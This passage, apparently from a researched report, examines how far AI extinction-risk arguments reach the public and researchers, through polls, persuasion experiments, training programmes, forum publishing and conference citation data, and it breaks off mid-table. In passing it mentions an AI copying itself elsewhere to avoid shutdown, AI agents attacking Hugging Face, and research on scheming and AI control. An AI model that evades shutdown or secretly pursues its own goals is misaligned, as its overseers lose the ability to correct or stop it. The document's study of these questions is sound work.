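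The Argument's staff expect priorities to change if the danger starts to feel real. Lakshya Jain, who runs its political data, compared AI with abortion. He said polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

### Extinction among other worries about AI

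Extinction also ranks low when people compare it only with other harms from AI. According to Transformer, it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 report by Seismic. In YouGov's April 2026 figures, 18 percent of respondents were "very concerned" about extinction, which YouGov asked about separately. For the 15 other possible effects of AI that respondents rated, that share ranged from 37 percent for the reinforcement of social biases to 63 percent for misleading deepfakes.

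People in Britain had similar priorities in 2023. The top three harms in a survey by the Office for National Statistics were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI researchers chose the same top three.

General dislike of AI is a poor guide to fear of extinction. Transformer cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters had a lower net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The poll measured people's feelings about AI, which may have had many causes. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

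The ranking changes when pollsters ask about control instead of extinction. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly under half said it of competing with China. In YouGov's list, "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" came second of 15, with 57 percent very concerned. Alignment researchers worry that losing control of AI leads to extinction. The public seems to care a lot about the loss of control but much less about extinction. But some respondents were surely thinking of computers rejecting their insurance claims rather than AI resisting being switched off.

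When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Still, a third of American adults is a large share to fear AI agents more than the people using them, if that fear circulates mainly among effective altruists and rationalists.

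### Who has heard of effective altruism

Far fewer people know of the movement that funded much of this work. The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, which surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse project. After weighting the results to match the national population, it estimated that 12 percent of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism if they saw it in a list of terms. But 8 percent would say the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities made up.

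Pollsters call an invented term like this a lure. It gives a rough way to correct for false claims. Suppose that a share *a* of people have really heard of a term, and that a share *f* of everyone else claims to know it anyway. The share who claim to know it is then

c = a + (1 − a) × f

which rearranges to a = (c − f)/(1 − f). For effective altruism this gives (0.12 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 4 percent. The correction assumes that people are equally likely to make a false claim about every term, and that can't be right. Only 5 percent claimed to know "longtermism", the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, so the same formula gives a share of about minus 3 percent. An unusual word like "longtermism" probably attracts fewer false claims than a phrase made of familiar words. At the other extreme, 21 percent claimed to have heard of "effective giving", and Rethink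 Priorities suspects that most of them had merely understood the phrase.

Rethink Priorities therefore added a second check. It asked people who chose effective altruism whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it. It did not count definitions copied from the internet. The survey found that 1 to 2 percent of adults knew what effective altruism was by a lenient standard, which only required an explanation to allude to some of the movement's core ideas, and about 1 percent or slightly less by a strict standard. Some people who had heard the name could not explain it, so the share who have heard of the movement is probably higher than 2 percent but well below 12 percent. Even 1 percent of American adults is about 2.7 million people, many times the number who take part in effective altruism.

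Its organisations and writers are just as obscure. These are the shares who claimed to have heard of each:

| Name | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| Sam Altman | 18% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | About 1% |

Rethink Priorities checked people's claims to have heard of 80,000 Hours by asking them to pick out what the organisation did from a list. Despite his bestseller, only 1 to 2 percent of people recognised Bostrom, about as many as recognised an invented person. Bankman-Fried, who promoted effective altruism before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in scandal, is far better known than anyone who writes about AI risk for the movement. People who knew of FTX rated effective altruism lower than those who didn't.

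Being little known is a different problem from being disliked. When Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who had not heard of it, in a few sentences that mentioned risks from AI, 57 percent reacted positively and 7 percent negatively. Rethink Priorities reported no figure for "AI alignment", and nobody seems to have measured how much of the public recognises that term.

### A familiar fear from an unfamiliar source

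Ford was right that the public doesn't know who these people are, but their subject can still be known outside their circle. If at least a quarter of voters think extinction from AI is likely and only 1 or 2 percent of adults can explain effective altruism, nearly all of those voters must be outsiders.

The people who know of effective altruism also differ from the people who worry about AI. Men are two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism, and awareness is highest among people who are well paid, well educated and between 25 and 45. The Seismic report found that women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although that figure covers all concerns about AI, not only extinction. In Politico's poll, the same share of people on the left and on the right, 17 percent, thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

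Most of these people could have picked up the idea from the news, a film or the head of an AI company without knowing that donors had supported any of the research or writing behind it. Donors can reach people who have never heard of them, as a foundation does when newspaper readers learn about a medical discovery it paid for.

The trend gives donors little reason to claim credit for the concern, though, since it was no more widespread in April 2026 than three years earlier. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The share was down to 36 percent in a poll of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, MarketingProfs reported, but YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025 and was 45 percent in April 2026. Over those three years, donors greatly increased their spending on AI safety, *AI 2027* drew millions of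 readers, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller. The funded work may have helped to bring concern back up after 2024, and the first poll was not a clean baseline, since it came only days after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

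## Experiments that show outsiders the arguments

Existential-risk material could fail to reach outsiders because they never see it or because it doesn't convince them. Most polls don't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers can do so by showing outsiders the arguments and measuring whether their views change. If they do, donors mainly need a bigger audience. If they don't, a bigger audience will help very little. These experiments don't measure how many people see the material in ordinary life, because the researchers choose who reads it.

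The best evidence suggests that brief contact makes members of the public slightly more worried. For AI researchers the evidence is much thinner.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomised experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. One of four groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would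 differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
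| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

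A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the adjusted p-values set a stricter standard.

A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step and nobody else moving. The effect is modest, but it is about what one could hope for from a minute or two of reading, and the result was nearly the same four months later with different people. The version with the ten-point scale is less convincing because its result could easily be chance.

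By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably seen some news about AI and extinction. The experiment therefore measured the effect of slightly more exposure, and someone who had never heard the idea might have responded more strongly. The headlines also imitated those in newspapers, while donors pay for essays and videos. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so the effect may have lasted for months or disappeared within hours.

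### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, as critics of existential-risk work often argue. If it does, participants who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The existential-risk arguments mostly didn't distract participants from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who saw the arguments rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm slightly higher. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This fall did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable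 of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, which fits the low ranking of extinction in national polls.

These results are good evidence that existential-risk arguments don't distract individual readers from other concerns, but they aren't evidence about institutions. A person can worry about one problem without worrying less about another, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend the same million on studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, counts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, but leaves open whether existential risk crowds out other concerns in funding, expertise and regulation.

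### Larger effects from weaker designs

Other studies report much larger effects on the public, but they lack a control group. *AI X-risk in the News* describes surveys in which people rated their concern before and after reading an article or watching a video from a mainstream outlet. Average concern rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale after items from *The Economist* and CNN, by 1.3 after items from CNBC and *Time*, and by 0.7 to 0.9 after items from Fox News. In ten similar surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

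The news items shifted people's answers two to five times as far on the ten-point scale as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Some of the difference may be real, because a whole article is more persuasive than a headline, and concern differs from a judgement about what AI can do. But people who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article can guess what result the researcher hopes for, and may answer accordingly. A control group that read an unrelated article instead would show how much people's answers drift anyway.

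The pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach* seems not to have measured participants' views beforehand. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks and then reported how their views had changed. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Those answers committed participants to nothing, and some people may have answered that way out of politeness after reading a warning.

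*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same weakness but is more informative, because it separates newcomers from people who already knew the subject. At the event, which lasted about an hour at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. Of about 180 attendees, 89 filled in a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

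| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. This pattern is what one would expect if the argument itself raised the estimates, since people who already knew it had less to learn. If social pressure alone had raised them, there is no obvious reason why the experts' estimates would not have risen too, although self-described experts may be harder to embarrass. The expert group is tiny, and its negative average comes from two people.

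Soares co-wrote both the study and the book, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the argument before, even though Harvard and a local bookshop had advertised the event to their own mailing lists rather than to effective altruists. Newcomers seem to be the easiest people to persuade but also the least likely to attend.

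### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes firmly that extinction is not the best topic for campaigners who want people to act. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages with 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

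The abstract says that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the six themes, so one has to come last even if all six would persuade people. It can't show whether the existential-risk messages raised concern, lowered it or had no effect on it. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and one unusual message can shift a theme's average. For example, without an odd message about AI as a therapist, which pulled the average down, the mental health theme would have scored about zero, neither liked nor disliked.

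Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and don't respond to dangers unlike anything they have lived through. If people push away reminders of death, extinction messages should make them defensive, but the evidence for that is poor. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the danger higher after reading about it. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality. The lack of personal experience seems a more promising explanation, and an event in 2026 provided a rough test of it.

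That August, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI in two rounds, with participants using a dial to register their reactions continuously as they listened. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what the AI agents had done. The new script had a "sizable persuasive effect".

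The two rounds were weeks apart, and participants may have heard about the attack from the news before the second, so the script may not account for the whole result. Still, the result fits the idea that people respond better to something that has happened than to a prediction, whoever makes it. Donors' arguments may have become much easier to accept, but because of an accident at OpenAI rather than better wording.

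Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* found that, of the ideas tested, the public liked longtermism least and liked reducing global catastrophic risks relatively well. People generally liked specific causes, such as AI safety, more than broad concepts. Outsiders who dislike longtermism or have never heard of effective altruism may therefore have no objection to work on reducing these risks.

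### What a small effect does to a national poll

YouGov found no more concern about extinction in 2026 than in 2023. This is compatible with the finding that contact with the argument makes people more worried, because an effect on the people who see the material shrinks when it is averaged over the whole population.

The most popular AI in Context video has had more than 10 million views. If every view came from a different American adult, and each viewer moved by 0.28 steps on a five-point scale, as Hoes and Gilardi's readers did, the average across 260 million adults would rise by 0.28 × 10/260, or about 0.01 steps. If the video was five times as persuasive as the few headlines those readers saw, the rise would be about 0.05 steps. A poll of 1,100 people would probably miss even the larger change, because its margin of error is about 0.07 steps (assuming that answers have a standard deviation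 of 1.2). To raise the national average by 0.1 steps, messages as persuasive as the headlines would have to reach 36 percent of adults, and the effect would have to last until the poll.

So lack of contact probably does much to limit the funded material's effect on public opinion, but it isn't the only limit. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of the US public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems were more important, often climate change. Telling this group, about 9 percent of the population, about the risk again is unlikely to change much, because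 they object to the priority it is given.

Education doesn't guarantee agreement either. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among those who came to hear Soares two years later, 93 percent agreed with it before he spoke.

### Researchers who read a passage

Only one of the studies here randomly assigned AI researchers to read different arguments. Midway through his survey, Field had software give each respondent one of four passages, which took less than five minutes to read:

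- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard;
- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about the dangers of other technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future;
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI.

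Before and after reading, respondents rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Afterwards they agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should worry about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's passage and the WIRED article had similar effects.

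Field takes this as a sign that researchers hold robust worldviews which a short text can't shift. He may be right, but his experiment was far too small to show it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, which leaves about 22 per passage. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × s/d)²

where d is the size of the difference and s is the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers. Field's respondents varied by 1.19 points in their first answers about overstated risks. If each person's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, s would be 1.19 × √(2 × 0.3), or 0.92. To detect an effect of 0.28, the size that Hoes and Gilardi found among the public, Field would have needed about 170 people per passage. With 22, he could reliably detect only a difference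 of about 0.8 points, which would be an astonishing result for five minutes of reading.

Agreement with some statements also had little room to rise. Before they read anything, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A few respondents were safety researchers, whose views the passages were unlikely to change.

The comments are more informative than the averages. When asked what was most implausible in the reading, one respondent complained about naive extrapolation from a graph. Another compared the passage to Ray Kurzweil's predictions that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Both had thought about the argument and were put off by a particular step in it. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, although the differences were small enough to be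 due to chance.

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports an older pilot study that points in the same direction. In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from those who had published conference papers, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. The researchers preferred technical texts written for people in their field, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Commenters noticed that "More Is Different", a series by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had done well and that Ajeya Cotra's writing had done badly.

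One commenter suggested that the unpopular essays, by Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were perhaps the most direct about extinction. In the commenter's view, gentler texts might win over more researchers but lead them to work on problems that matter less for survival. The pilot can't test this because it measured whether researchers liked the texts, not whether the texts changed their minds, let alone their research. Its list of texts is also out of date.

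### After an hour of conversation

Gates's 97 interviews exposed researchers to the arguments much more intensively. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates responded to objections. When a researcher said that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, Gates would reply that a system as clever as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. The invitation had not mentioned risks from advanced AI, and few interviewees knew the details of the argument beforehand.

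Five to six months later, in July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new action at work. The email also asked for permission to publish transcripts, so Gates did not send it to the other 11, who had already given permission. Of the 82 people who replied, 42 (51 percent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15 percent) reported a new action.

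A response rate of 95 percent is excellent, and the follow-up came after half a year, far later than in any of the other studies. If people had been saying yes to everything, the two figures would have been closer together. But they had to judge for themselves what the interview had caused, which is hard. Several striking AI systems came out in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato, which could play video games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. In those two months, the predicted date for a weak form of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved much closer, even though nobody had interviewed the forecasters. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed would have changed their views anyway. If Gates had interviewed half of them about something else, comparing the two halves would have shown how much the arguments contributed.

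A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement either. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded later, or they may just have remembered an interesting disagreement. The question was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show which way their beliefs moved.

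The question about action is closer to what donors care about, though a "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. All 12 people who reported one had either told Gates that they would not work on alignment or had not been asked. Thirteen others had said during the interview that they might be interested in such work, but none of the 11 who answered the follow-up had done anything new. This could be chance, since at the overall rate of 15 percent, a group of 11 would report no action about one time in six. But nearly all the interested researchers had told Gates that they wanted to learn more first, or that they needed a specific research problem or some incentive to work on it. An hour of argument had given them a reason to care about alignment, but most of them still had no obvious way to start.

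## Who joins the field and who cites its research

University groups, career advisers and training programmes try to help people like Gates's interviewees enter the field, and existential-risk donors pay for many of them. Anyone who changes career because of this help has taken action, the strongest of the four senses of reach. Outsiders who use safety research in their own papers have also been reached, but to a lesser degree. Evidence of career changes and citations doesn't depend on asking people whether they have heard of alignment.

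### Routes into the field

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. University groups came first (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx (12 percent). Sixty percent is a high figure because respondents could name any influence, and some named a partner or their own curiosity.

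The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how many people came into the field through effective altruism. Some of the programmes Coefficient funds teach AI safety to people with no tie to the movement, and some of the other 40 percent may have named a LessWrong essay or a friend who was an effective altruist. People may also have named an influence that came long after they first heard of the problem. Someone who read *Superintelligence* at 16 and joined a university group at 20 might well name only the group.

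Coefficient wanted the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and a funder can most easily find people its grantees already know. If Coefficient recruited respondents that way, the 60 percent figure is too high for the field as a whole.

The 82 people who named a university group support the critics' view that people enter AI safety through a few channels funded by the same donors. But a student who goes to a first meeting out of curiosity is usually an outsider, so these groups also show that funded work reaches outsiders and changes what they do.

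In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an imaginary student's route into the field. She studies computer science and worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads forum papers on how to make those models safer. They say her story is close to many real careers. After studying the field's forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, they concluded that its members form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their account, the community keeps its influence because its members spread out into companies, universities and policy organisations. If so, much of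 its reach comes from the people it recruits and sends elsewhere, which audience figures would not measure.

These routes seem to bring in a narrow range of people. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women about nine to one, and only four called themselves conservative. About 60 percent had been involved for less than two years, so the field was recruiting quickly.

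Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong. The survey therefore can't show how many alignment researchers read LessWrong, and it probably missed many who don't, such as professors who took up the subject on their own. The field may be more varied than these answers suggest. More than 55 percent of respondents thought that alignment should draw on more disciplines, but they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about this. Some of the insularity may persist because people who would like less of it think few of their colleagues agree.

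### Twenty times as many applications

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Transformer reported that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS now rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does.

This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show where the applicants came from. Suppose the number of MATS applicants rose twentyfold, from 100 to 2,000, and 90 of the original 100 were effective altruists or rationalists. If the mix stayed the same, the number of outsiders rose from 10 to 200. If the number of insiders only tripled, to 270, there are now 1,730 outsiders, about 87 percent of the total.

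The true figure is probably between the two. The effective altruism movement is unlikely to have grown twentyfold in three years, but a larger share of its members may be applying, and rejected applicants can reapply to MATS. Asking applicants where they first came across AI safety would answer the question much better than counting them does.

Donors don't account for all the new interest in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that it has become a "super, super hot topic" in universities, where computer science departments have no trouble attracting students. Many MATS applicants may have become interested because of ChatGPT.

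Even if most applicants are outsiders, the people who get in may not be. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a "random person from the internet". This makes sense for a small team with little time, but if many teams hire this way, many outsiders could apply without changing the field's membership much. A census of the field would not include the rejected outsiders, even though they acted on what they heard.

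### Publishing on the forums

Many alignment researchers publish their work first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read both, but to post on the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by publishing good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough.

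David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, urged several safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine-learning conferences instead. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, reports three reasons they gave for not doing so:

- "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."
- They did not know how to write machine-learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

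The first reason is almost exactly what critics accuse the field of. But Krueger was retelling a few conversations in a stylised form, so it is unclear how many researchers felt this way. He also criticised only people outside universities and the big companies. The other two reasons suggest a lack of skill and time more than a lack of interest in outsiders.

Krueger added the cynical thought that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their work, because people who want to join in must come to them, and more skilled competitors are less likely to turn up and show that they are wrong. A commenter replied that outsiders only need to follow a link to the Alignment Forum. Another pointed out that people who skip publication lose citations and risk having others take their ideas. Krueger answered that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. A link helps only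 people who know that the forum exists and trust it enough to read it, even though the work is open to everyone. Transformer quotes Krueger as saying that some of the claims on LessWrong lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very confident.

Researchers who work apart from a neighbouring field also risk repeating its work. The best-known complaint concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs by examining its internal parts. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, said that the many newcomers trained in AI safety programmes "don't meaningfully engage" with the established conferences and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" known methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Publish or perish*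 similarly complained that forum discussions of "semiotic physics" applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new.

These complaints are about failing to listen, but they also show that outsiders had come across the work. Some language researchers went further and took up the subject. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability, joking that students need supervisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." Donors' money therefore changed what some outsiders studied, though not necessarily their beliefs about extinction.

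### The case for speed and trust

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has even less reason to wait. Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many were having ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice.

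Ordinary machine-learning researchers also avoid the delay by posting papers on preprint servers before review. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. So skipping conferences is not, by itself, good evidence of insularity. Computer science conferences also have their own insiders. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

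One of Krueger's critics, an alignment researcher who works on neuroscience, had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He was confident that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time writing journal articles. Authors sometimes told him he might be the first person outside their circle to read their papers closely. Another commenter replied that he was unusually good at approaching people compared with the typical forum writer.

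A preprint can appear as quickly as a forum post, in a place where other scientists will look for it, so speed is a good reason to avoid journals but not to write only for the forums. Preprints take some extra work, though commenters disagreed about how much, because moderators of the main preprint archive had rejected some forum posts that did not look enough like papers. One commenter, looking back at Krueger's post, wrote that the community had moved significantly towards academic publishing over the previous two years.

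People in small groups who trust one another can share unfinished ideas and skip much of the checking that strangers require. This trust becomes a problem when it replaces checking by people who disagree. A 2025 paper described in Transformer compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. It warned that a tight-knit group that already expected dangerous AI could read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety researchers document their methods and share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can challenge the results without knowing anyone involved.

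### Safety research at the main conferences

Safety papers have nevertheless become common at the conferences that Krueger wanted people to use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The number of AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). About 97 percent of them appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. If the 2025 papers had about three authors each, they had close to 4,000 authors in total, counting people more than once if they wrote several papers. It's hard to believe that nearly all of these people belonged to the effective altruism or rationalist communities.

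Most of this research, however, covers topics that appeal to people who never think about extinction. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of safety papers. Companies need the last two to make chatbots that behave well enough to sell. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or AI control, which means limiting the damage a system could do if it worked against its operators. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

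That conclusion goes a little too far, since each paper had only one main topic, and some people study interpretability precisely because they fear a deceptive AI. Silva also left out workshops and preprints, where much of the research on scheming first appears. Still, university researchers seem to have taken up the field's methods much more readily than its most distinctive concerns. The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Chatbots had just given thousands of researchers something new to study, whether or not they had a grant from an existential-risk donor.

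Silva mainly wanted to find out whose harms the field studies. Only 11 percent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of those on AI ethics, and none named Black communities. The definitions explain part of this contrast, because they put most studies of social bias under ethics. But the contrast also fits a complaint from two of McLean's interviewees that the field neglects AI ethics.

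### How separate safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They took 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and scored each by the share of its keywords that were about safety. They then combined the scores of each author's papers into a score for that author. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of the pairs who had written a paper together were both in safety or both in ethics.

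Their other figures show how they got this result. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 ties between the camps, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within one camp is then

(277 + 214)/(277 + 214 + 100) = 491/591, or 83.1 percent.

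This leaves no category for ties to people with mixed records, who made up 51 percent of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the ties as connecting people who work only on safety or only on ethics, but two such people from opposite camps could never have a tie, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The ties between camps must therefore involve people with mixed records whom the calculation assigned to one camp.

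The method also exaggerates the separation. A paper that two people write together counts towards both their scores, which makes them more likely to end up in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. With camps of about these sizes, roughly half of the ties in a shuffled network would stay within one camp, so 83 percent is far above chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between a person's papers and label, so it can't correct for the exaggeration.

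Chance is the wrong comparison because people write papers with colleagues who study the same subject. Computer vision and reinforcement learning would also look separate by this measure. Roytburg and Miller did not repeat the calculation for two specialties whose researchers have no dispute with each other, which would be needed to show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

Their figures for longer chains of co-authors suggest a smaller gap. A chain of two steps links people who have never worked together but share a co-author. These are the shares of pairs that a chain of a given length or less connects:

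| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
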